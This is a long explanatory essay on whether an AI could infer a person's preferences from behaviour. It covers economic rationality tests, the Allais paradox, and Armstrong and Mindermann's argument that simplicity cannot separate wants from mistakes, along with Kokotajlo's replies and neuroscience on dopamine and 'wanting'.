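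In *Ever Since Allais* (2025), Dembo, Kariv and colleagues tested 50 decisions per person against three standards of rationality, and fewer people counted as nearly rational as the standard became stricter. With an index of 0.95 as the threshold, 63.1 per cent of subjects fitted some utility function in which more is better. When the function also had to respect stochastic dominance, 28.0 per cent did. Only 16.1 per cent fitted expected utility theory, in which a gamble is worth the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) uses the same method and attributes each drop in a person's index to the requirement that was added. In data from three other large experiments, Echenique, Imai and Saito likewise found many people whose choices were consistent with maximizing utility but not with maximizing expected utility.

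The weakest of these requirements is easy to meet. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility* describes an experiment in which worms chose between two kinds of bacteria at different "prices". Their average choices across seven budget lines did not violate GARP. Averaging over all trials hides the inconsistencies of individual worms, and seven lines give fewer chances to fail than twenty-five. Even so, passing such a test is weak evidence of good judgement.

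Choi and colleagues, however, conclude that their index captures an ability to make good decisions in many areas of life. They found that households in which the person managing the money scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth, after allowing for income and education. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on this in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* They studied two years of supermarket records for 1,055 shoppers in southern China, who also made 22 decisions each in an experiment much like the Dutch one. The shoppers' consistency in the experiment was unrelated to their consistency in buying meat and vegetables.

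The supermarket data are cruder because all of a month's meat is counted as one good with one price. Chen and colleagues also found that shoppers' consistency depended on things like the season, the time of day and discounts. Some apparent inconsistency may therefore come from people wanting different food in winter and summer. An economist who lets preferences vary with the season will find fewer mistakes in the same receipts.

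### How finely to describe the options

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) calls the idea that choices can be consistent or inconsistent in themselves "essentially confused". He argues that an observer cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. He answers yes to the title question of his later paper, *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?* (online 2012).

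One of his examples is a guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Offered a small slice and a medium one, she takes the small one. When the host adds a large slice, she takes the medium one. Under a standard consistency condition, adding the large slice should not change her choice between the other two. Anyone who knows that she is trying to be polite will see that her behaviour is consistent, but someone who knows only which slices she took cannot tell whether she is being polite or is confused.

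The usual reply is that the observer has described the slices too coarsely. Taking the medium slice and leaving a larger one for others is different from taking the largest slice on the table, and the guest can consistently prefer the first and avoid the second. This makes the polite guest's choices consistent, but the same method can make anyone's choices consistent. Suppose a man chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea. If each drink counts as a separate option depending on the alternative, so that "tea when the alternative was coffee" differs from "tea when the alternative was juice", his three choices involve six options, each appearing only once, and no longer form a cycle.

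The philosopher John Broome concludes that requiring consistent preferences rules out nothing until someone says which differences between options may count. He proposes treating two outcomes as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. Applying this rule means judging what a person may reasonably care about. Broome uses this point against what he calls moderate Humeanism, the view that reason can require a person's preferences to be consistent with each other but gives no grounds for criticising any of them individually.

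The best-known case comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953. In a common version, people first choose between

- A: a million for certain
- B: a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing

and then between

- C: an 11 per cent chance of one million, otherwise nothing
- D: a 10 per cent chance of five million, otherwise nothing

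Many people choose A and D. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the values of nothing, one million and five million. According to expected utility theory, choosing A over B requires

0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0)

while choosing D over C requires the opposite:

0.11 u(1) < 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0)

No values satisfy both. The choices break economists' independence axiom, under which a part common to two gambles should not affect the choice between them. A and B share an 89 per cent chance of a million. C and D are the same gambles with that part replaced by an 89 per cent chance of nothing.

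A defender of people who choose A and D can say that getting nothing from B is worse than getting nothing from D, because someone who chose B gave up a certain million. Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, one million 1, five million 1.2, and winning nothing after turning down a certain million −2. Then A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.12 + 0.89 − 0.02 = 0.99, while C is worth 0.11 and D is worth 0.12. With these utilities, a person who chooses A and D maximizes expected utility.

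That is a fair description if the regret is a good enough reason to treat the two kinds of nothing as different outcomes, and an excuse if it isn't. Many economists have preferred to change the theory, giving up independence but keeping consistent ordering and stochastic dominance. Dembo and colleagues found that giving up independence deals with the smaller part of the problem. For 85.1 per cent of their subjects, the index fell further from a perfect score to the score for respecting dominance than from that score to the one for expected utility.

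*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) defends the moderate Humean against Broome. It argues that standard decision theory assumes the description of a problem already includes everything relevant to the person choosing, so the theory doesn't determine whether that description is legitimate. This may well save the view that Broome attacks, but it doesn't help an AI that starts from behaviour alone, because the AI also has to find out what is relevant to the person.

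### Which restrictions give "rational" content

The fully rational decomposition describes options as finely as possible. The values it assigns in one state do not limit those it assigns in another, so no contradiction can arise.

A restricted reward function may depend only on things that recur from one situation to another, such as fruit, money or sleep, and must value them in the same way each time. It also can't be indifferent between all outcomes, since a flat function would meet that condition trivially. Under both restrictions, some behaviour no longer counts as rational. Dziewulski and colleagues cite a 2015 result by Philip Reny that extends the GARP test to infinitely many observations, so an AI with a person's whole policy could in principle apply the test to every budget she might face. Judging by the experiments, nearly everyone would fail. An AI that accepted these restrictions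 and still concluded that people are fully rational would be wrong, so Armstrong's claim depends on an AI that doesn't accept them.

Ben's case shows what each restriction adds. He scrolls only when his phone is within reach. Suppose neither the value of scrolling nor the value of sleep can change from night to night. Then Ben can be fully rational only if the two values are equal, because scrolling must be worth at least as much as sleep on the nights when he scrolls and at most as much on the others. If the AI also rules out indifference, it can conclude that Ben makes a mistake on some nights.

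It still can't determine which nights, because that depends on whether he wants sleep or wants to avoid it. Carla's purchases likewise showed that she overpaid on one of two days, but not which one. To determine which nights in Ben's case, the AI also needs the premise that sleep is good for him by his own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions because they concern what people want or what counts as an error, and observation alone cannot supply them.

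The assumption that the phone doesn't change the value of sleep is also normative. Most people would accept both this and the assumption that Ben wants to sleep. They would probably be right, but Ben would behave the same way if they were wrong.

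## Whether the simplest explanation makes people rational

All five rows of Ben's table fit what he does, but some look like better explanations than others. When several theories fit the same facts, scientists usually prefer the simplest one, a rule called Occam's razor. Applying the rule requires no premise about Ben or sleep. So if the simplest row were the one in which Ben wants to sleep and his phone keeps him up, an AI could agree with Ben's friends without making any normative assumption.

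Armstrong argues that a preference for simplicity would not be enough to let machine learning work out a person's biases and rewards together. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, raises the possibility of learning both in an introduction to Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*. It is reasonable to hope that simplicity would help, because the world has a lot of structure and methods that expect structure do well in it. Armstrong and Mindermann note that many results saying nothing can be learned without assumptions lose their force once simple hypotheses start out more probable than complicated ones.

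### Counting bits

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million digits that alternates between 0 and 1 has low complexity because one line of code can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because there is no pattern to exploit and the program has to contain the whole record. K(π) is the complexity of a policy π, and K(p, R) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both a planner p and a reward function R.

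We can turn this into a rule for belief by giving each explanation a starting probability that halves with every extra bit. An explanation that is 10 bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of its weight, and one that is 20 bits longer gets about a millionth. Twenty bits is less than three characters of ordinary text. A whole human policy might take a billion bits to describe, but this does not affect the ratios between explanations, because every compatible pair has to reproduce that policy and so shares those bits. As before, further observation does not change the ratios.

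No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so no real AI could apply this rule exactly. We assume that one could in order to see what would follow, just as we assume that the AI knows the whole policy.

A more serious difficulty is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. The complexities that any two general-purpose languages assign differ by at most a fixed number of bits, which is the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That difference matters less as the amount of data to compress grows, but here a few bits can decide the ranking, and a translator may take thousands. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that someone could tailor a language to make a sensible account of human preferences exceptionally simple.

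### Why the degenerate pairs are short

Armstrong and Mindermann exclude eccentric languages by considering only "reasonable" ones, in which each of a few basic operations adds at most a small number of bits, c, to a program. These operations apply a planner to a reward function, build the degenerate pairs from a policy, and negate both members of a pair. Each takes no more than a few lines in their pseudo-code.

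Now take any compatible pair (p, R), however sensible. A program that outputs this pair needs one more operation, applying p to R, to output the policy. Therefore

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c

A program that outputs the policy also needs only one more operation to output a degenerate pair, such as the one in which Ben wants exactly what he does:

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + c

Putting the two together gives

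K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + 2c

If the program produces the anti-rational pair by reversing the signs of the rational one, that adds another c. No explanation of a person's behaviour, however good, can be much simpler than the degenerate ones, which is essentially the paper's Proposition 7.

How much this should reassure or worry us depends on c. If c is 10, a degenerate pair may be up to 20 bits longer than the simplest pair, and so may have only a millionth of its weight. A referee of an earlier version of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper made a similar objection. The number of pairs that might be simpler than the degenerate ones grows exponentially with the constant, so the referee wanted an upper bound on the constant before being impressed. Proposition 7 shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest pair in complexity, but an AI that follows Occam's razor chooses the simplest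 pair, which may not be degenerate.

The simplest explanation need not make people rational, even if the degenerate pairs do come first. The rational pair needs an operation that finds the action with the highest value, and the anti-rational pair needs one that finds the lowest. The indifferent pair needs neither, so in many languages it will be the shortest of the three. An AI that relied on simplicity would then believe that people want nothing, and would call them rational only in the empty sense in which they are also anti-rational. Armstrong's claim still holds, since he says only that the AI could conclude that people are fully rational, but simplicity doesn't particularly support that conclusion.

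### A pair and its negative

Proposition 8 compares any pair with its own negative. Reversing both signs is one of the basic operations, and doing it twice restores the original pair. Each can therefore be at most c bits longer than the other:

|K(p, R) − K(−p, −R)| ≤ c

So an AI that prefers simple explanations will not strongly favour "Ben wants to sleep" over "Ben wants to avoid sleep".

Even if neither of the two is strongly favored in this sense, one could still be 32 times as probable as the other if c is 5. Which one is favored may depend on whether the programming language has a built-in command for finding the highest value or the lowest. Economists usually speak of maximizing utility, while engineers often speak of minimizing cost. A command for finding the highest value may make a planner that pursues reward slightly shorter to write than one that avoids it, and a command for finding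 the lowest may do the reverse. If an AI concluded for this reason that Ben wanted to sleep, its conclusion would reflect the language designer's choice of command rather than anything about Ben.

This is the strongest part of the argument. It requires no theory of human psychology, and it applies to the best possible account of a person as well as to silly ones.

### The pair that people would endorse

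The endorsed pair is the account of Ben that people who know him would accept after enough thought. Proposition 7 puts the degenerate pairs within a few bits of the minimum, but does not determine where the endorsed pair falls. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the endorsed pair is not close to the minimum (Conjecture 9). They argue for this but do not prove it.

One argument is that the endorsed pair is complicated, because it has to describe people's biases, their limited memory and foresight, and all the things they care about. Another is that philosophers, economists and others have long tried to write such an account down, and nobody has found a short one.

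The third argument is more precise, and most of the later dispute is about it. For each state, take the value of the action the person chooses there and subtract the value of the best action available:

B(s) = R(s, π(s)) − the highest value of R in state s

This function, B, records where a person falls short according to a given reward function, based only on immediate reward. B is 0 in every state if Ben wants exactly what he does or wants nothing, and −1 in every state if he wants anything except what he does. A very simple program can print any of these values. Under the endorsed pair, B is −1 when the phone is within reach and 0 when it is not.

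Ben's B is still short because his toy world has only two situations. For a real person, B has to distinguish every mistaken choice from every choice that is not a mistake. Armstrong gives the example that paying more for something because of an irrelevant number one has just seen is a bias, while paying more for chocolate because it tastes better is not. The argument is that the endorsed pair must take more bits to write down than the policy, because the pair contains all these verdicts and the policy does not.

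An earlier version of the paper presented this claim as a theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the policy and B together take at least 5C bits more than the policy alone, where C is a constant like c, and it followed that the endorsed pair was longer than the degenerate ones. The same referee called the assumption strong and unjustified, and thought they had chosen the number 5 to make the proof work. The referee found the explanation in their reply convincing and raised the paper's score, but the published paper still presents the claim as a conjecture, which seems right.

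### If the endorsed pair is the shortest route

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, thinks these arguments do not establish the conjecture, because an explanation can be complicated and still be the simplest one. A person's policy comes from a large, messy neural network shaped by a varied world, so every way of producing it will be complicated. The arguments would have to show that the endorsed pair is more complicated than the shortest program for the policy, but the pair might be that program. Perhaps the shortest way to describe everything Ben would do is to state what he wants and how he pursues it, and then work out the result.

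If so, the ranking flips. Suppose a degenerate pair takes 20 bits more than the policy, and reversing the signs of the endorsed pair adds 5 bits. The table lists all lengths relative to the shortest program for the policy.

| | If the endorsed pair needs extra information | If it is the shortest route to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Degenerate pair | +20 bits | +20 bits |
| Endorsed pair | +40 bits | −5 bits |
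| Negative of the endorsed pair | +45 bits | 0 bits |
| Weight of the endorsed pair relative to the degenerate one | about one millionth | about 34 million times |

In the second column, the endorsed pair is slightly shorter than the policy, because the program for the policy has to produce the pair and then use another 5 bits to apply the planner to the reward function. A degenerate pair is built from the policy, so its shortest program has to contain the endorsed pair, followed by instructions for turning the resulting policy into a degenerate pair. An AI working through programs from the shortest upwards would therefore reach the endorsed pair first.

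Propositions 7 and 8 hold in both columns. The negative of the endorsed pair is also only slightly more complex than the pair itself in both, so even in the case most favourable to Occam's razor, these numbers would give the AI odds of 32 to 1 for the endorsed pair over its negative. If reversing the signs added no complexity, the odds would be even.

A tailored language illustrates the same point. Suppose we add to an ordinary language a single short command that outputs the endorsed pair for Ben. The basic operations are as short as before, so the language is still reasonable, and the endorsed pair is now very short. But Ben's policy is now very short too, since a program can get it by applying the planner to the reward function, and so are the degenerate pairs. They can be at most a few operations longer than the endorsed pair, but requiring a reasonable language doesn't determine whether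 they are longer or shorter.

### More information and more bits

Kokotajlo objects to the third argument on the grounds that something can contain more information without being more complex. Any particular way of producing a policy contains information that the policy does not, if only about which of the many possible ways it is. This is true even of the shortest program that produces the policy, which cannot be more complex than the policy because the policy's complexity is defined as that program's length. He gives the example of a long row of nines. The instruction to print that many nines is shorter than the row, yet it contains information that the row lacks, such as how to spell some English words.

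Armstrong answered with an analogy to two files, each compressed as far as possible. The first unpacks into a picture and a blank page. The second unpacks into the same picture and another one that is large, detailed and at least partly independent of the shared picture, so the second file has to be bigger. The shared picture represents the policy, the blank page represents the dull B of a degenerate pair, and the additional picture represents the B of the endorsed pair.

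Kokotajlo replied that this begs the question, and there is a way to see what they actually disagree about. A program that outputs the endorsed pair can, with a short addition, output both the policy and B. Apart from a small constant, the length of the shortest program for both is

K(π, B) = K(π) + K(B | π\*)

where π\* is the shortest program for the policy and the last term is the number of extra bits needed to get from that program to B. Armstrong's files are different sizes if the last term is large. If the endorsed pair is the shortest route to the policy, the last term is tiny, because a program can find the planner and the reward function inside π\* and read B off from them. So Armstrong is right about how complexities add up and Kokotajlo is right that this alone doesn't give the conclusion. Everything depends on the last term.

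Armstrong accepts that there could be a simple way of getting from the policy to B. But he takes the fact that nobody has found one as evidence against it, and says that no elementary mathematical manipulation of the policy produces anything suitable. He later restated his view in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, saying that people's biases and preferences together contain more information than their full policy does, so an AI needs something beyond the policy to work them out. Stated without qualification, this argument is open to the reply about the row of nines.

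However, a program that derives B from the policy need not be especially long. The policy includes what people would say if asked which of Ben's choices were mistakes. One commenter on the dispute suggested that such remarks ought to rule out the degenerate pairs. Armstrong replied that they are only more behaviour, like what Ben tells his friend at breakfast. But the suggestion does limit how complicated the endorsed pair can be, because a program could contain the policy, a question about mistakes, and an instruction to build B from the answers people would give.

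This might be what Armstrong has in mind when he allows, in the same later piece, that a simple reference could be enough for an AI that already understands human concepts. Suppose the question and the instruction together take a hundred bits, roughly the information in twenty words of English. That is tiny compared with a whole human policy. Yet if it leaves the endorsed pair a hundred bits longer than a degenerate one, the endorsed pair gets less than one part in 10³⁰ of the degenerate pair's weight. An AI could therefore be nearly certain of a wrong answer even though the right one takes only a short sentence more to specify. The conjecture can also hold without the endorsed pair being enormously complicated, as long as the shortest program for what a person does isn't already organized around what she wants.

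### Laws, starting conditions and launch codes

Kokotajlo's other objection is that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by combining laws L with initial conditions C. If E is the complete history of events, then L(C) = E, which has the same form as p(R) = π. Degenerate versions are just as easy to build. In one, the universe starts empty and the law is that E then happens. In another, the initial conditions are the whole of E and the laws do nothing. Each version is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for E.

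The remaining arguments also apply to physics. The true laws and conditions are complicated. They contain more information than the history of events, because they also determine what would have happened if things had started differently. Physicists have worked on them for centuries without finishing. If these are good reasons to think that we can't use Occam's razor to find what people want, they are also good reasons to think that we can't use it to find the laws of nature, a conclusion few philosophers of science would accept on these grounds.

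A commenter replied that physicists mostly want to predict events, which doesn't require the right split. Any pair that outputs E will do, just as any compatible pair predicts Ben. Armstrong similarly argued that physicists with unlimited intelligence and data could solve their problem, while someone looking for Ben's preferences would still be unable to find them.

Kokotajlo answered that physicists also want to know what would have happened otherwise, such as whether anyone would have fired nuclear missiles if the launch codes had appeared on the internet. Someone who believes in the void and the law that E happens will change the initial conditions, find that the law still produces E, and conclude that publishing the codes would have done no harm. So physicists also need the right split between laws and initial conditions, and most trust simplicity to help find it. The first commenter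 agreed that a search guided only by simplicity and accuracy would probably not find laws that could answer such questions, but he took this as a reason to doubt Occam's razor in physics, not to trust it in psychology. Another participant thought a physicist could do without the split by adding the imagined event to the record of what has happened and asking what is likely to come next.

The best reply came from a commenter, who looked at what the data contain. A law of nature takes one state of the world to the next, so a single history shows the same law acting on an enormous number of different conditions. A dropped cup, a tide and an orbiting moon all test the same law of gravity. Anna's policy, by contrast, shows her planner acting on only one reward function, which the AI cannot see. Physicists can change the conditions in an experiment, but the AI cannot set Anna's reward function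 and see what her planner does with it. Even if someone changed what Anna wants, by persuasion or with a drug, the AI would see only her new behaviour and would again have to decide whether p or R had changed.

This reply explains why simplicity can be trustworthy in physics and less so here, though it does not prove Conjecture 9. Writing a law once and reusing it across millions of cases takes far fewer bits than listing what happens in each. A separate statement of what Anna wants also saves bits if many of her choices serve a few aims, and some of them surely do. But the program can make that saving without dividing everything else between wants and mistakes the way people would.

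The two subjects also differ in whether a reversed sign matters. Kokotajlo argued that if Occam's razor can't separate a pair from its negative, then in any science it can't separate a theory from a version with something inverted twice. That is true. For example, physicists could call every positive charge negative and every negative charge positive, and the force between two charges would be the same because it depends on their product. The choice of convention doesn't matter because nobody uses half of the theory by itself. But an AI that wants to help Ben does use half of the pair. It keeps R, discards Ben's planner, and pursues R with a better planner, so a sign that made no difference to the predictions now determines whether Ben gets any sleep.

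### Excluding the degenerate pairs by hand

The three degenerate pairs are easy to recognize, and Armstrong says that two bits of information would rule them all out. He is not much worried about them. He worries about which pair would then be the simplest of those left.

One suggestion is that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex. This excludes all three pairs, because one half of each pair contains the whole policy and the other half is trivial. Limiting the complexity of just one half would not exclude them all, since the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the other two have very simple planners. But Armstrong and Mindermann describe a way around the equal-complexity rule too. It divides all situations into two groups by some simple test, then uses the indifferent pair in one group and the rational pair in the other. Ben, for example,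 might scroll automatically and want nothing when his phone is in reach, but want exactly what he does when it is in another room. For a real person, the test could be whether the day of the month is even. Both halves of the combined pair are complicated, but the pair is as absurd as the ones it replaces.

If the test in such a hybrid takes 10 bits to describe, the hybrid is about 10 bits longer than a degenerate pair and gets about a thousandth of its weight. But there can be up to 1,024 different tests of that length, so the hybrids together may have about as much weight as the pair that the rule was meant to remove. If hybrids were forbidden too, other bad pairs would take their place. Armstrong thinks that by the time a programmer has excluded every bad pair this way, she will have specified the good one by hand.

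Kokotajlo replied, correctly, that if the endorsed pair is the shortest, the AI never reaches the hybrids. The commenter who had discussed prediction thought the endorsed pair was very unlikely to be the shortest. If there are N pairs of about the same complexity, and simplicity has no special connection with what people would endorse, the chance that the endorsed one is the shortest is about 1 in N. Kokotajlo objected that a search for simple programs doesn't choose at random. A theory with a pointless twist is always longer than the same theory without it, which is how Occam's razor rules out such theories elsewhere. So the 1 in N estimate is fair only for pairs that are not twisted versions of the endorsed one, and nobody knows how many of the N pairs are twisted versions.

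### Charging for running time

Length may also be the wrong measure of simplicity, because it ignores running time. The pair in which Ben wants exactly what he does is short but slow. To find the action with the highest value, the greedy planner has to evaluate every action, and for each one the reward function runs Ben's entire policy to check whether he takes that action. If he has a thousand actions available and his policy takes a million steps to run, choosing once takes a billion steps.

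In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures of complexity that include running time. One, from the computer scientist Leonid Levin, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. The other adds the running time itself. Running the policy a thousand times instead of once adds about 10 bits to the complexity of Ben's pair by the first measure. By the second it adds 999 million, which rules the pair out as the simplest explanation.

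The indifferent pair has no such problem, because its planner ignores the reward function and runs the policy once. For the other two, Armstrong and Mindermann let the planner read the program for the reward function instead of just evaluating it. If the program has the form "1 if the action is what the policy does, otherwise 0", the planner runs the policy once and returns its action. Otherwise, it compares all the actions as before. It always makes the same choices as the greedy planner, but is much faster for this reward function. Under both measures, the complexity of all three degenerate pairs is then close to the policy's again.

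Kokotajlo thinks that speed is a better guide than length for a finite mind. In his example, intelligent beings evolve in a universe with simple laws, simulate our world, and write out one person's policy in giant letters. The program "run that universe until the letters appear, then read them" might be the shortest description of the policy, but it has nothing to do with how the person's mind works. If the program took 10¹⁰⁰ steps, the second measure would rule it out, while Levin's measure would add only 332 bits, which might not be enough to rule it out.

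The appendix extends Proposition 7 to the new measures but not the conjecture, so Kokotajlo's objection applies again in a new form. A brain has to choose quickly and with little energy. If it does this by representing what the person wants and planning how to get it, a description of that process could be among the fastest ways of producing the person's behaviour as well as among the shorter ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's trick shows that the degenerate pairs still score low on the new measures, but not that the endorsed pair scores higher.

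### What the shortest program might look like

Kokotajlo gives one case where people do seem to use Occam's razor to infer what somebody wants. A man says he cares about the poor, but he gives little, gives conspicuously, and gives to charities that achieve nothing. We can suppose he does care and add a separate excuse for each fact, or we can suppose he wants his friends to think he cares, which explains all three facts. Many people would choose the second explanation because it is simpler.

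This example shows how simplicity can help within limits. Both explanations assume that the man is fairly competent at getting what he wants, and that he values things like the welfare of others or the approval of his friends. Nobody considers that he might want his friends' contempt and be perfectly incompetent at getting it, though the sign reversal guarantees that this explanation is about as short. Once we have more or less fixed the planner and the kind of thing a person can want, simplicity helps a great deal in choosing among reward functions. The economists' tests and the restaurant program of Evans and colleagues rely on similar limits.

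Without those limits, the endorsed pair seems unlikely to come first. A program that reproduces everything a person would do has to include how he walks, how he mispronounces certain words, and what he does under anaesthetic. The shortest such program might describe how his brain develops and responds to the world, with no part that corresponds to R. The commenter who discussed prediction said he would be astonished if people had a reward function in their heads that drove their behaviour. Kokotajlo similarly expects better theories of the mind to describe it in new terms. He thinks the simplest account of a person will have many components, and that people will then argue about which of them an AI should be faithful to and which it should try to improve on. He therefore suspects that Occam's razor is insufficient, although he does not think Armstrong and Mindermann have shown it.

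## Whether brain data would settle the question

The results so far treat a person as a rule that turns situations into actions. An AI with access to all human data could also study the brain that produces the actions. Two brains can produce the same actions in different ways, just as a pocket calculator and a child both give 56 for seven times eight, though the calculator works it out in binary and the child remembers a table. If Ben's wants and mistakes are somewhere in his brain, an AI might find out which of his five rows is right by looking there.

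Engineers call a system a black box if they know only what it does, and a white box if they can also follow its internal steps. An AI that knows Ben's policy has complete black-box knowledge of him. A perfect brain scan would add white-box knowledge of every cell, every connection and how activity spreads between them. It would not show what the parts are for, such as which cells hold his beliefs and which hold his preferences. To identify Ben's reward function, the AI would need that information too, which is called structured white-box knowledge. People have a little of this structured knowledge about each other, even without white-box knowledge. They can tell that a speaker who freezes on stage is afraid, though they know nothing about her neurons.

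### Two programs at a poker table

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has the last decision. She can call, which means matching his bet and comparing cards, or fold, which means giving up the hand. A seven, two tens, a queen and a king lie face up for both players to use. Alice holds two more kings, which gives her three kings and two tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is one of the 990 pairs he could have, so she would beat a random pair 989 times in 990. But Bob has been playing very confidently, as if he had the tens.

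Alice may want to win Bob's money, or she may be attracted to him and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. She calls, so either she wants to win and is relying on the odds, or she wants to lose and is relying on Bob's manner. Armstrong and Mindermann write each possibility as a short program. The estimate of 0.1 in the table is only an illustration.

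| | Program for money | Program for love |
|---|---|---|
| Information it uses | Alice's cards and the cards on the table | Bob's behaviour |
| Estimated chance of winning | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Rule | Call if the chance is above 0.5, otherwise fold | Call if the chance is below 0.5, otherwise fold |
| Action in this hand | Call | Call |

Nobody could use this call to tell the two programs apart, but anyone who reads the code can see that one has the goal of winning and the other has the goal of losing.

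Watching another hand could distinguish the money program from the love program without examining the code. If Alice had poor cards and Bob looked confident, the money program would fold and the love program would call. *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a post that the appendix cites, accepts that we could learn a human Alice's motives from how she responds to Bob's flirting or what she tells her closest friends, but points out that this assumes she pursues love or money the way people usually do. By Theorem 1, a possible Alice could want love and still act in every situation exactly as the money-seeking Alice does. The code would add something to a complete policy only if it could separate programs that agree on every hand.

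We can make such a pair by renaming one variable in the money program from "chance of winning" to "chance of losing". The program now describes a woman who believes that good cards lose and calls when she expects to lose. The calculations are the same, so she plays every hand as before. Her mistaken belief about cards is part of the planner, so renaming the variable has the same effect as reversing the signs of p and R.

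### What the labels rest on

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that reading the code works only if the names in it mean what they seem to mean. A computer runs the program the same way whatever the variables are called. The question of how a symbol inside a system connects to the thing it stands for outside is known as the symbol grounding problem. This problem is harder for a brain than for Alice's program, because brain cells have no names and the AI has to supply them.

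*Figuring out what Alice wants part II* suggests some evidence that would help. The part of the program that evaluates the cards is easy to identify because its output rises with the strength of Alice's hand. The part that evaluates Bob is harder to identify. Its output falls when he looks confident, but if Alice thinks he is bluffing, a low number could mean that she expects to win. Suppose this part learns from experience, and its output for a confident Bob goes down after he looks confident and then turns over strong cards. An estimate of her chance of winning should change in this way. If we interpreted the output as her chance of losing, we would have to say that she learned the wrong lesson every time.

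This is good evidence if Alice learns competently, but people often don't. The same post describes a game of Codenames in which Bob says "aquatic" to point his teammate Alice to the word "dolphin". Alice chooses "New York", which is on the coast. Her program contains a map of how Bob associates words, and the map gets worse each time she updates it. If we went only by how the map learns, we would relabel it as its opposite and conclude that she is trying to lose. The post suggests looking at more of the program before deciding. If the map belongs to a larger model that she uses whenever she sees or thinks about Bob, then she is probably trying to understand him and failing. Most people would judge a friend the same way, but they would be relying on their sense of what an honest failure looks like.

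In his talk, Armstrong draws an agent as a diagram of boxes and arrows. Observations flow into a box for knowledge, and a little of the information also reaches a box for preferences. Together the two boxes determine an action, which changes the world and so the next observation. If someone erased the labels, we could swap "knowledge" and "preferences" and the diagram would still work, because both boxes receive information and both contribute to the action. We could also move the boundary between the boxes, since each contains many smaller pieces, and count nearly all of the pieces as knowledge and only a few as preferences.

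Daniel Filan, another AI researcher, replied that people mean more by "preference" than just anything in the head that affects decisions. For example, someone who prefers a thing is more inclined to choose it. Armstrong agreed that a richer notion was needed. He said even the bare diagram had ruled out a huge number of possibilities, though not nearly enough.

Filan's condition counts against the simple swap, since knowing that a cinema is open does not by itself incline anyone to go. But Ben may prefer sleep and still scroll whenever his phone is beside him. The condition can therefore only describe a tendency, and someone has to decide how strong that tendency must be. We could also require preferences to change more slowly than beliefs. That works for a glance at a train timetable, which changes what a traveller believes but not where she wants to go. It works less well for Ben, who may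 want his phone within a second of seeing it but has believed since childhood that the earth is round.

### Looking for rewards in the brain

Neuroscientists face the same labelling problem with dopamine, a chemical that some brain cells use to signal to others. An influential theory holds that these cells signal reward prediction errors, which many learning programs also use:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

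Here r is the reward the animal has just received, V(s) is the future reward it expected a moment ago, V(s′) is the future reward it expects now, and γ is the discount factor. If a monkey receives a drop of juice worth 1 without warning, the error is 1. If a light comes on before every drop, the monkey learns to expect juice when it sees the light. Without discounting, the unexpected light then produces an error of 1 and the juice produces none. If the light comes on and no juice follows, the missing juice produces an error of −1.

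Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, note that dopamine cells often respond more to a learned cue for a reward than to the reward itself. This fits the theory, but it means that an AI could not read the reward function directly from these cells. Rearranging the formula gives

r = δ + V(s) − γV(s′)

For any recording of δ, each choice of V gives a different r. Potential shaping creates the same ambiguity for an observer of behaviour. To remove it, the AI would have to identify the cells that encode the predictions, V, which would require more labels.

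Even the right r would only be the signal that trains the brain, which may not match what the person wants. Cocaine raises dopamine directly. If the brain treats that rise as a prediction error, the drug will keep seeming better than expected, no matter how often the person takes it. From the same recordings, the AI could conclude either that cocaine really is worth that much to him or that it corrupts the signal, as the shower did for the household robot.

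### "Wanting" and "liking"

In the 1980s, most researchers thought that dopamine produced pleasure, including Robinson and Berridge, psychologists at the University of Michigan, until experiments on rats led them to doubt it. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do. After experimenters destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions, rats stopped eating, drinking or pursuing any other reward on their own. But they still licked their lips normally when someone put a sweet solution in their mouths.

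Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine drives "wanting", the pull that a reward or a cue for it exerts on an animal, but not "liking", the pleasure the reward gives. They put "wanting" in quotation marks because it can be unconscious and can go against what a person sincerely says she wants.

*Wanting what hurts* (Nguyen and Berridge, 2025) reports an experiment that separates the two about as far as possible. The experimenters made cells in rats' central amygdala, a region deep in the brain, sensitive to laser light. They put each rat in a chamber with a metal rod that gave an electric shock when touched. The laser switched on whenever the rat came within two centimetres of the rod. Control rats had the same laser but no light-sensitive cells.

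The control rats soon learned to stay away, and averaged 1.75 shocks a day over three days. Rats with light-sensitive cells of the effective types took about 14 a day. When the researchers put a barrier in front of the rod, these rats climbed over it and took a shock 10 to 12 times in 20 minutes, compared with 1.4 times for the controls. On the fourth day the researchers left the laser off, and the rats took two or three shocks. When the researchers switched it back on the next day, the number rose to about 11.

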